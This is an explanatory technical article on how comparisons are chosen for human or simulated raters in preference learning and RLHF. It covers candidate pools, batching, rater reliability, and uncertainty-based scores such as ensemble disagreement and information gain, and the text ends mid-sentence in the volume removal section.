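# Choosing which comparisons to show human raters: batch query selection in preference learning, and why uniform sampling is hard to beat

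## What is being chosen: comparisons, batches and the reward model

Preference learning trains a machine-learning model from judgements about which of two outputs is better. A rater reads two answers to the same question, or watches two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks one. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output raters pick. Chatbot developers rely on the technique, mostly under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct answer for a model to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

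Human judgements cost money and time. They were cheap in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and the experiments needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives medical assistance as an example of expensive labelling, because each label may require expert knowledge and careful thought. In either case, there are usually far more possible comparisons than anyone will pay for, so someone has to choose which ones to show raters.

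### The collection loop

In a comparison query, a rater sees two outputs side by side and chooses the better one. The policy is the model or agent whose outputs the developers want to improve. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a score, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. They then train the policy to produce outputs that score well.

Christiano and colleagues ran this as a continuous cycle. The agent acted, pairs of clips went to the raters, and the reward model learned from every comparison collected so far while the agent trained on its scores. Systems for language models have kept the same shape. The pipeline that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, built to collect preference data goes through these steps:

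1. Generate outputs. For each prompt (a question or instruction to a chatbot), 30 different language models each write an answer.
2. Form candidate pairs. Thirty answers make 435 possible pairs for every prompt. The unlabelled comparisons that could go to a rater are the candidate pool.
3. Choose a batch, meaning a set of queries picked together before any of their answers has come in. Melikidze and colleagues pick one pair per prompt.
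4. Collect the labels. In their experiments a large language model stood in for the human rater.
5. Refit the reward model on the new labels together with all the old ones.
6. Repeat with the next group of prompts.

Selection methods choose comparisons when a batch is due, using scores from the last refit of the reward model, before raters have answered any of the comparisons in that batch.

### From choices to scores

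Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so the two need a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward of A, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards give 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these predictions, so, as Liu and colleagues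 point out, comparisons can reveal only the relative rewards of outputs.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The usual measure of failure is the log-loss, which adds up, over all labelled comparisons, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output the rater chose:

log-loss = −Σ log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

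For the pair with a reward difference of 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater picks A, as the model expected, and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A model that predicted 50% would incur 0.69 either way. An unexpected answer also produces a larger correction: picking B pushes the two scores together with a force proportional to 0.73, while picking A pushes them apart with a force proportional to 0.27. So if the model already predicts an outcome at 99% and is right, the comparison teaches it almost nothing. Much of the case for choosing queries carefully starts from this fact.

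Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of that answer and a frozen reference model's probability of it. It then minimises the same log-loss.

### Why labels come in batches

Asking one question, refitting the model, and using the result to pick the next question is possible in principle but impractical for two reasons. Raters work in parallel, so most would sit idle while one answered. Refitting is also slow, and Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, call frequent updates prohibitively expensive at the scale of language models.

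In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) timed both approaches on simulated robot control tasks. Choosing queries one at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds per query on four of the tasks, long enough for a person to notice the wait. Choosing ten at once took about three seconds per query. Part of the gap arose because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of robot movements, while the batch methods picked from a ready-made list of 500,000 pairs.

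*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared schedules that refit at different frequencies, with queries in batches of 64. The offline schedule collected every label on the starting policy's answers and trained only afterwards. The periodic schedule retrained from scratch after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. The online schedule slightly adjusted the reward model and the policy after each batch. More frequent updating helps, and the periodic and online schedules both beat the offline one. But repeated training from scratch soon takes too much compute, so the online schedule makes small adjustments instead.

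When queries are chosen in a batch, later choices cannot use earlier answers. Suppose the reward model's predictions are still uncertain about whether raters prefer short or long responses. The ten queries with the most uncertain predictions may then all compare a short response with a long one. If raters saw the queries one at a time, their first three or four answers might settle the matter, and the remaining queries could cover something else. In a batch of ten, all ten have already been sent. Melo and colleagues found that scores designed for picking single queries do select redundant ones when applied to a whole batch. Zhao and Jun treat one-at-a-time selection as the special case of a batch of size one, and larger batches require choosing more queries before seeing any of their answers.

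### Active and passive selection

Active selection means choosing queries using the current model's predictions or its uncertainty. An active method typically gives each candidate an acquisition score, a number that ranks candidates by how useful the raters' answers should be, and sends the highest-scoring ones to the raters. For example, Asghari and colleagues had a policy write sixteen answers to a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, then scored every pair. The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

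Passive selection means choosing queries without using anything the model has learned from labels. Its simplest form is uniform sampling, which draws queries from the pool at random with equal probability. Passive selection is broader than random selection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Suppose we sort a pool of 10,000 queries into ten topics before collecting any labels, then take 20 from each topic. This design is passive because no label has influenced the choice, but it isn't uniform, because a query from a small topic is much more likely to be chosen than a query from a large one.

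*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) describes a mathematically related design. It represents each output as a list of numbers, its features, and picks the set of pairs whose feature differences spread out over the largest volume, ignoring the reward model's predictions. This selection is passive if the features come from a fixed language model. But if they come from the reward model's last layer, which changes with each refit, the choice of pairs depends indirectly on earlier labels and is no longer clearly passive.

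A cruder passive rule, which Melikidze and colleagues call DeltaQwen, always pairs the answer of a small model from the Qwen 3 family with the answer of a large one. It uses no rater and simply labels the large model's answer as the preferred one. Because such rules exist, an active method's advantage over uniform sampling may come from something a passive rule could have done just as well.

### Uncertainty, noise, diversity and coverage

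A reward model can be uncertain about a comparison for two reasons. The first is model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty), which more labels would remove. For example, a model trained on thousands of labelled answers about cooking and none about tax law cannot predict which of two tax answers will be preferred, even when one contains a gross error and nearly every accountant would choose the other. The second is label noise (also called aleatoric uncertainty), the randomness in raters' answers that would remain however much data the model was trained on. If raters split evenly between two equally good summaries of a news story, ten thousand more labels would only confirm the split.

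Raters' answers are noisy. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75% for data of this kind, and Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. Liu and colleagues stress that raters also differ in values and expertise, so a model given each rater's identity could predict some of what otherwise looks like noise.

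The reward model predicts 50% in both the tax case and the summary case, so its prediction alone can't be used to distinguish them. One common remedy is to train several reward models on the same labels and measure the spread of their predictions, which is called ensemble disagreement. Three such models might predict 90%, 50% and 10% on the tax question, but all predict close to 50% on the summaries. The average is about the same in both cases, but a large spread, as on the tax question, suggests that labels would help.

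Diversity is how much the queries in a batch differ from one another. Coverage is how well the labelled queries represent the whole pool, so that no part of it is far from a labelled query. Suppose eleven candidate queries are numbered 0 to 10, with similar queries next to each other, and the budget is two. The most diverse batch is 0 and 10, but it leaves query 5 five steps from the nearest label. Choosing 2 and 8 gives a less diverse batch, only six steps apart, but better coverage, since every query is within three steps of a label. Coverage also depends on which queries were labelled earlier. If 0 and 10 already have labels, choosing them again gives an equally diverse batch but adds no coverage.

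### Three yardsticks

Whether a selection method has worked depends on the measure used. The most direct measure is how well the reward model predicts raters' choices on held-out comparisons, which are labelled comparisons not used to train it. This can be calculated as how often the model gives the chosen output the higher score or, as Biyik and colleagues do, as the probability the model assigns to the raters' choices.

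Most developers care more about the quality of the trained policy. They often measure it by win rate (the share of cases in which a judge prefers the new policy's answer to the old one's) or by scores on standard tests. The two measures can diverge. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with DPO against several automatic judges. With the weakest judge, win rates could exceed 90% while accuracy on general benchmarks dropped by more than 10%, so a high win rate alone may not mean that the policy has improved.

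Theorists tend to measure error on the worst prompt. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, report the largest gap, over all prompts, between the reward of the best available answer and the reward of the answer the policy picks. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, also prove a worst-case bound for a method that chooses which prompts to ask about. Zhao and Jun object that a gap of this kind depends only on which answer is picked as best. A reward model that identifies the best of three answers has a gap of zero even if it ranks the other two in the wrong order, so Zhao and Jun instead require it to order every pair correctly.

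Whether a selection method beats uniform sampling can depend on whether the policy or the reward model is evaluated. In the experiments of Melikidze and colleagues, policies trained on DeltaQwen's pairs gained an average of 0.137 over four benchmarks, against 0.046 for uniformly sampled pairs. Reward models trained on the same two data sets gained 0.100 with DeltaQwen and 0.278 with uniform sampling. Both differences are far larger than the run-to-run variation they measured. DeltaQwen led on all four policy benchmarks, but about two thirds of its advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how well people would like the answers.

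Average and worst-case accuracy can differ just as sharply. Das and colleagues construct an example, given here with round numbers filled in, that has 1,000 prompts with two answers each and a budget of ten labels. In 999 of the prompts, the better answer differs from the worse one in the same way; in the last prompt, it differs in another way. Ten uniform draws will almost certainly miss the odd prompt. The reward model then learns the common pattern, gets 999 prompts right, and picks the wrong answer on the last, where raters would have preferred the other answer 99.9% of the time. The example is contrived, and the error matters much more if the odd prompt asks for the safe dose of a drug than if it asks for a limerick.

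Choosing comparisons actively is worthwhile only if the labels it saves are worth more than the computing and delay it adds. The active method that Oh and colleagues tested took about 20 times as long per round of querying and updating as uniform sampling, which often does well anyway, and it brought no consistent gain in win rate. Asghari and colleagues, however, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what their offline schedule achieved with 200,000. Their raters were simulated, and part of the saving came from constant updating rather than the choice of pairs, but a tenfold saving would justify a lot of extra computing if each label took a doctor's time.

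## Setting up the collection: the candidate pool, the batch size and the raters

Before an active method scores any comparisons, its developers must decide where the candidates come from, how many queries to send at once and who answers them. These decisions limit how much selection can help. An acquisition score can only rank the comparisons in the pool, and even a well-chosen query yields little information if the rater can't tell the two outputs apart. In some experiments, changing the pool improved the policy more than using a more sophisticated score did.

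### Most pools begin with a random draw

There are usually too many possible pairs to score them all. A store of 100 robot recordings, each 1,000 steps long, contains about 95,000 50-step clips, and those clips make more than four billion pairs. Most active methods therefore draw a manageable number of pairs at random and score only those. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they intended to show, then kept the tenth with the most ensemble disagreement. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which compares preference-learning methods on a set of simulated robot tasks, also used a random draw as the first step of every active method it tested.

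Even active selection is partly random, because it can choose only from the candidate pairs that were randomly drawn. If one pair in a thousand shows a robot about to fall, and a developer draws 100 candidates for a batch of ten queries, the chance that any of them shows a near-fall is under 10%. Drawing 3,000 candidates would raise the chance to 95%, but the developer would have thirty times as many pairs to score. A small draw also limits the damage from a bad score, because it stops the batch from filling up with the most extreme pairs in the whole store.

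### When the candidates all look alike

At the start of training, the candidates may be too similar for any method to choose well between them. An untrained robot policy moves its joints almost at random, so nearly all the clips look alike. If no clip is much better than another, the Bradley-Terry model gives each clip in a pair a near 50% chance of being preferred, and raters can only guess. A chatbot that words all its answers to a prompt the same way causes the same problem.

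These early labels can take up a large part of the budget. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons for their robot tasks from an untrained policy, and 500 of the 5,500 for each Atari game.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, a training method for simulated robots, widened the pool by having the robot explore before anyone labelled anything. During this phase, the robot earns reward for getting into situations unlike the ones it has already been in:

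1. The robot acts, and the system stores every state it passes through, such as the positions and speeds of its joints.
2. For each state, the system finds the distance to the k-th nearest stored state, where k is a small fixed number.
3. The reward for reaching that state is the natural logarithm of the distance. A state 0.1 units from its neighbour earns −2.3, and a state 10 units away earns +2.3. (The system also rescales these rewards as it goes, to keep their spread steady.)
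4. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect more of this reward, which pushes it towards states it has rarely visited.

The sum of these logarithms estimates the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely and evenly they are spread. After 10,000 steps, the robot has a varied set of movements, and the first queries come from those. No label has influenced the pool at this point, so uniform sampling can benefit from its variety as much as any active method.

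Exploration seems to help. Lee and colleagues tested it over ten runs on a four-legged walking task, with 1,400 labels from a scripted rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. With exploration, the robot learned faster and ended up walking better. Adding exploration to their own version of the Christiano method also helped on two of three tasks. But better queries may not explain all of the gain. A robot that has already practised moving has a head start on walking, and PEBBLE also reuses the exploration data when it trains the policy. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

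### Keeping up with the current policy

An initially varied pool of clips goes out of date as the policy improves and reaches situations that no early clip showed. Christiano and colleagues tested the extreme case by collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it behaved oddly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. Presumably the early clips contained plenty of missed balls and very few winning shots, so the reward model would have learned much more about losing points than about scoring them.

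Collecting labels throughout training fixes this only if the queries show the policy's current behaviour. Many robot-learning methods, including PEBBLE, are off-policy, meaning that they store past behaviour and keep training on it alongside new experience, which saves a lot of simulation time. But if the queries come from the same store, many of them will show behaviour that the policy has already abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* and argued that it explains why elaborate selection methods often do little better than random choice. Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement doesn't prevent it, because reward models can disagree strongly about behaviour that the policy will never show again.

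Their first demonstration was a toy task in which an agent had to cross a square from (1, 1) to (10, 10), with only eight comparisons to learn from. Both uniform sampling from the whole store and selection by disagreement tended to pick clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned much faster when recent clips were picked instead.

The remedy takes very little code. PEBBLE normally draws its queries from the last 100 recordings of the robot. Hu and colleagues cut this to the last ten on most tasks and chose at random among those. On three simulated walking and running tasks, this change alone improved PEBBLE's performance considerably with the same number of labels. They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store of recordings, in case it held useful behaviour that the policy had missed, but performance fell.

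Their full method has larger gains, but these can't all be attributed to selection, because the method also trains the policy more heavily on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. With 100 labels on a walking task, it scored 803 on average, against 389 for PEBBLE with disagreement-based queries and 949 for an agent trained on the true reward. On a door-unlocking task, the difference was much smaller, 80% success against 74%, and the standard deviation across five runs was about 38 percentage points for both methods. A scripted rater gave all the labels.

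There is also a mathematical argument for staying close to the policy. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the situations that the current policy visits, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. Then the average error in the estimated long-run value of the policy's actions is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

where α is the error from the value estimation itself. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can grow to an error of 1 in the long-run value. Reward errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the formula at all.

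However, the bound is about judging the current policy, and improving it may require knowing about behaviour it hasn't produced. Hu and colleagues reply that searching the old store turns up good behaviour only by chance. This is a fair point about a robot whose store holds mostly its own earlier, clumsier attempts, but it is less convincing for chatbots, where other models can supply answers that the policy could not yet produce, as in Melikidze and colleagues' 30-model pool. PEBBLE's exploration also fits this advice, because it is meant to make the policy's own behaviour more varied before the first label, when there is no good behaviour to stay close to.

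Methods that generate fresh outputs from the current policy for every batch start with candidates that match the policy. A mismatch can still develop if the policy keeps training while raters work through a large batch.

### Batch size and schedule

A large batch requires fewer refits, but its scores and outputs are older by the time the last answers come in. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues used 2,000 labels for the four-legged robot, in sessions of 200 with 30,000 training steps between them. The reward model could therefore influence the choice of later queries only about ten times. For tasks with a robot arm, they used 10,000 labels in about 200 sessions of 50, with 5,000 steps between sessions.

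These settings don't show which batch size is best, because in the walking tasks the batch size shrank with the total number of labels. With 1,000 labels, each batch had 100, and with 500 labels, each had 50.

Developers also have to decide how to spread the labels over time. There are reasons to put more of them early and reasons to hold some back. A poor reward model at the start can teach the policy bad habits that are hard to undo, while later labels are the only ones that can cover the situations a better policy reaches. Christiano and colleagues compromised with a rate that declined as training went on. In the Atari games, it was roughly proportional to

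5 million / (t + 5 million)

where t is the number of frames so far. The rate halves after 5 million frames and falls to a third after 10 million. They also trained the Atari reward model on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that a growing pile of old answers would not drown out the new ones.

The choice of schedule may not matter much. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared a uniform schedule, with the same number of queries in every session, against a decaying one that began with twice as many and an increasing one that began with half as many, keeping the total the same. Over ten runs of each, neither the decaying nor the increasing schedule brought a big gain in most of the tasks. A uniform schedule is therefore a sensible default, though the test used a rater who never made mistakes and changed the opening batch only by a factor of two. This finding doesn't contradict the Pong result,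 in which every label came at the start.

Raters don't always keep to a schedule. Christiano and colleagues reported that their contractors labelled at uneven rates, and traced one robot's irregular progress to a single contractor who departed from the plan. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of scripted labels, and often only as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. They suggest human error and disagreement between contractors as possible reasons, along with the uneven pace, since a burst of labelling covers only the narrow range of situations the agent is in at the time.

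### What raters can judge, and how quickly

The length of each output affects how useful a label is and how long the rater takes to give it. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame, and that single frames would have required significantly more comparisons for the same result. With very short clips, raters spent a while working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, answer time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. They aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range and ended up with one to two seconds.

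The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for a training run costs about $25. At these prices, an expensive selection method would have to save a lot of labels to pay for itself.

Raters' preparation and the answers they can give also matter. Contractors on the Atari tasks had to play the game for five minutes before judging it. Besides choosing a clip, they could click "tie", which counted as half a vote for each side, or "can't tell", which removed the comparison from the data. Even so, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

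Queries that are hard for the reward model are often hard for people too, because a prediction near 50% may reflect two equally good outputs. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To rule out half of the possible speeds with one correct answer, the robot shows one movement at 4.9 metres per second and another at 5.1. But the owner can't see the difference, so the answer is a guess.

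A popular selection rule called volume removal has this flaw built in. It looks for the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. For a question with two options, its score works out as

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the chance of the first option winning, averaged over all the candidate reward functions. The score peaks at p = 0.5. If both options are the same clip, every candidate reward function predicts exactly 50%, so this useless question gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search for the best question tends to stop at an imperfect one.

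They propose scoring each question by the model's uncertainty about the answer minus the rater's expected uncertainty. Two questions can both have an average prediction of 50%, and so one bit of model uncertainty, but get different scores. If every candidate reward function predicts 50%, the rater's expected uncertainty is also one bit and the score is zero. If half the candidates are almost certain of one option and half are almost certain of the other, the question is easy for the rater whichever candidate is right, so the rater's expected uncertainty is close to zero and the score is nearly one.

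The same approach gives a rule for when to stop collecting. The robot should stop once no question is expected to provide enough information to justify the burden of answering it, such as the time it takes. Continuing past that point doesn't help, because a question's expected information can't grow as the answers to other questions come in.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the new rule on people, 15 in two computer simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the new rule's questions easier on all three tasks, and preferred the behaviour it led to on the two tasks where they were asked about it. No one answered randomly chosen questions, though. In separate simulations, the new rule led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than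 uniform sampling. Random pairs are often easy to judge because most aren't close calls.

### Simulated raters and what they leave out

Most of the evidence on query selection comes from simulated raters or from AI models used in place of people. A program can label comparisons instantly, so researchers can do many runs, and when the labels come from a known true reward, they can measure exactly how well the policy did. Even Christiano and colleagues, who hired people, did only one run per task with human labels, compared with three to five with scripted ones. In the PEBBLE experiments with human raters, the authors did the rating themselves.

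A perfect scripted rater hides the cost of hard questions. It would correctly answer the question about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second every time, which favours any method that seeks out close calls. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref partly to correct this. Its simulated raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the difference between the clips' true rewards multiplied by a number β, which sets how consistently the rater picks the better clip. At β = 0, the rater flips a coin, and as β grows, the better clip wins more and more reliably. Each imperfect rater in the benchmark has a single flaw:

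| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Follows the formula with β = 1, so close pairs are nearly coin flips |
| Mistaken | Finds the better clip, then gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough |
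| Declaring ties | Answers "equal" if the two rewards are close |

The short-sighted rater gives about two thirds of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip. The thresholds for skipping and ties are a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip, so these raters become more demanding as the policy improves.

Wrong answers did the most harm. Policies often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken raters, and softening the labels to allow for errors barely helped when tested with the mistaken rater on one walking task. But on the four-legged robot, raters who skipped some comparisons or declared ties led to better policies than the rater who always picked the better clip. One likely reason is that a forced choice treats a tiny difference like a large one. If clip A earns 10.1 and clip B earns 10.0, the label "A is better" pushes their scores apart, while "equal" correctly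 keeps them close.

On the same robot, queries chosen for the reward model's uncertainty drew more ties than other queries but produced better policies, which complicates the case against hard questions. Close calls may do little harm when raters can say they see no difference, and more when they have to guess. A tie button takes almost no effort to add, so it is probably worth including whenever an active method chooses the queries. However, these ties were simulated, and a tired person may well click "tie" to avoid thinking.

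### Choosing which rater to ask

Raters also differ, so a system can choose who answers a query as well as which query to send. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that give each rater a separate β. For two outputs whose rewards differ by 1, a rater with β = 3 picks the better one 95% of the time, a rater with β = 1 does so 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.1 does so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The system then computes an acquisition score for each combination of query and rater and sends out the best ones.

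A less reliable rater can give more information about an obvious pair, so it makes sense to save the most reliable raters for close pairs. The amount of information one answer gives about the size of the reward difference is proportional to β² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better output. For a close pair, with a difference of 0.2, one answer from a rater with β = 3 gives about as much information as eight answers from a rater with β = 1. For an obvious pair, with a difference of 3, the less reliable rater's answer gives about 40 times as much information as the more reliable rater's, because the more reliable rater would pick the better output almost every time whether the difference was 3 or 6.

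All this assumes that each rater's reliability is known. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates it as the answers arrive. The raters judge single actions as right or wrong instead of comparing two outputs, but the same idea could apply to comparisons. The method alternates between two steps. It estimates which actions are good, weighting each rater's answers by their estimated reliability, then uses the result to update the reliability estimates. If a rater is right 90% of the time, each "right" from that rater multiplies the weight on the action by nine. A "right" from a rater who is right half the time has no effect, and one from a rater who is right only 10% of the time divides the weight by nine. The system requests ratings only for the actions whose estimates are most uncertain. Agents learned faster on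 most of the tasks, which included simple games and a simulation of blood glucose control in diabetes, but these results are preliminary and all the raters were simulated.

A single reliability number per rater is also crude, because a nurse may be excellent at judging answers about medication but poor at judging computer code. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that let reliability vary with the type of prompt, including one that uses these varying reliabilities to choose the conversation and the rater together.

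A harder problem is that these methods can treat disagreement as error. Suppose that 80% of raters like jokes in a chatbot's answers and 20% find them irritating. A model that assumes one shared set of preferences will rate the second group as unreliable, and a system that favours reliable raters will then send that group fewer and fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues argue that developers first have to decide what to estimate, which could be an average preference, the preferences of a particular group or those of each user.

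## Scoring a single comparison by the model's uncertainty

An active method ranks the comparisons in its candidate pool, most commonly by the reward model's uncertainty. Uncertainty-based rules give a comparison a high acquisition score if the model can't predict the rater's answer, or if several versions of the model predict different answers. The rules differ mainly in whether they separate label noise from model uncertainty, the only one of the two that a label can reduce.

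Two queries show why this matters. Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same labels, and each one predicts the chance that a rater will prefer the first output:

| Query | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two equally good news summaries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B: two answers about tax law | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An answer to A can't favour any of the three models over the others, because they all made the same prediction. Models 1 and 3 disagree on B, so the answer will be evidence against one of them. A good score should therefore rank B above A.

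### Margin and entropy

The simplest score is the margin, the absolute difference between the two outputs' predicted rewards. The method sends raters the pairs with the smallest margins. It needs only one reward model, and it takes very little computation because the model scores single outputs rather than pairs. With 30 answers to a prompt, the model runs 30 times, and subtracting the scores gives the margins used to rank all 435 pairs.

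Entropy measures the uncertainty of the predicted preference in bits. If p is the predicted chance that the first output wins, the score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5. A reward difference of 1 gives 0.84 bits, and a difference of 3 gives 0.28. In the Bradley-Terry model, p depends only on the reward difference, so for a single reward model, margin and entropy rank every pair in the same order. (With an ensemble the orders can differ a little, because averaging rewards isn't quite the same as averaging probabilities.)

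Both scores rate A and B equally, so neither distinguishes a true tie from a lack of knowledge. The average prediction is 0.5 for each query, so the entropy is 1 bit for each. The margins also match, because the three models' estimates of the reward difference in B (−2.2, 0 and 2.2) average to zero.

This would do little harm if every comparison in the pool had about the same amount of label noise, because the model would then have most to learn from the comparisons it was most uncertain about. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested uncertainty-based selection on summaries of Reddit posts in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. For each label, their method drew 16 comparisons at random from about 93,000 and revealed the human answer to the one with the prediction closest to 50%. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly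 chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspect that noise varied so much between comparisons that it masked the model uncertainty. If so, many of the labels went to queries like A.

### Ensemble disagreement

With several reward models, a method can score a query by how far their predictions spread. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance of the K predictions from their mean:

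variance = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

Query A scores 0. Query B scores (0.16 + 0 + 0.16) / 3, or 0.107, so disagreement puts them in the right order.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, use a cruder version that counts votes. Each model votes for the output it predicts will win, and a tie counts as a vote against the first output. They score the query as f(1 − f), where f is the share of votes for the first output. A has no votes for the first output and scores 0, while B has one vote in three and scores 0.22.

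Votes lose a lot of information. With three models, the score can only be 0 or 0.22, so it can't rank the queries that split the vote. It also doesn't reflect how strongly the models disagree. Predictions of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 score the same as 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. If one model's prediction for query A rose from 0.5 to 0.501, A would score as high as B, even though the variance of the predictions would hardly change.

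Even the variance ignores how noisy the rater's answer will be. Suppose three models predict that the first output will win with probability 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on one query, and 0.02, 0.12 and 0.22 on another. The variances are identical, but the first query's answer will be close to a coin flip whichever model is right, so it's weak evidence for any of them. On the second query, a win for the first output would be surprising but quite informative, because one model gives it a probability of 0.22 and another only 0.02.

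Christiano and colleagues chose queries by the variance across three models. They called this method a crude approximation and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

### Information gain

Information gain makes up for the noise that variance ignores. The previous section described it as the model's uncertainty about the answer minus the rater's expected uncertainty. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the models' separate entropies:

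information gain = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

For A, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. For B, the first term is 1 bit and the second is the average of the separate entropies, 0.47, 1 and 0.47, which is about 0.65 bits. The gain is therefore about 0.35 bits.

The same number measures how much the answer narrows down which model is right. Before the answer to B, each of the three models has a weight of one third, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the rater picks the first output, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that model gave to this answer, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The weights become 7%, 33% and 60%, and the uncertainty falls to 1.23 bits. If the rater picks the second output, the weights become 60%, 33% and 7%, so the uncertainty falls by 0.35 bits either way.

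For the two queries with identical variance, the information gain is 0.02 bits for the noisier one and 0.05 for the other. When the predictions are close together, the gain is roughly

variance / (1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄(1 − p̄) is the noise in a single answer. In effect, information gain is disagreement divided by label noise.

Choosing questions one at a time could be short-sighted, since the best first question may not belong to the best series of questions. For information gain, Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot that always asks the highest-scoring question from a fixed list needs at most three times as many questions as the best possible series to collect at least 95% of that series' information. The bound does not account for errors from estimating the score with a limited number of samples, and it applies only to questions chosen one at a time, not to batches.

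Information gain relies on each model's probabilities being well calibrated. When models are overconfident, label noise looks like uncertainty that another label could reduce. Suppose a query is really a tie like A, but the models have memorised a handful of noisy labels and predict 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. The gain is then 0.84 bits, far above B's, although the answer is pure noise.

In practice, ensemble disagreement sometimes does better than information gain, even though it is the simpler score. Shin and colleagues compared the two on simulated tasks, using a fixed set of recordings. They first checked which tasks needed a reward function, and found that on many standard ones the policy did about as well with a reward of zero everywhere. On the five tasks that passed this check, disagreement beat random queries on four and information gain beat them on three. Disagreement also beat information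 gain on three of the five. These results are averages of only three runs. The scripted rater also always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so its answers had no noise and information gain had little chance to show its main advantage.

### Volume removal

Volume removal comes from robotics, where the reward is often a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Every possible set of weights is a hypothesis about what the person wants. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed asking the question whose answer removes the most volume from the space of hypotheses. In a driving simulation, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

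After each answer, the method multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that answer. The volume removed is the total weight lost in this step, before any rescaling. If the first option wins with average probability p, that answer removes a share 1 − p, and the opposite answer removes a share p. The expected share is therefore

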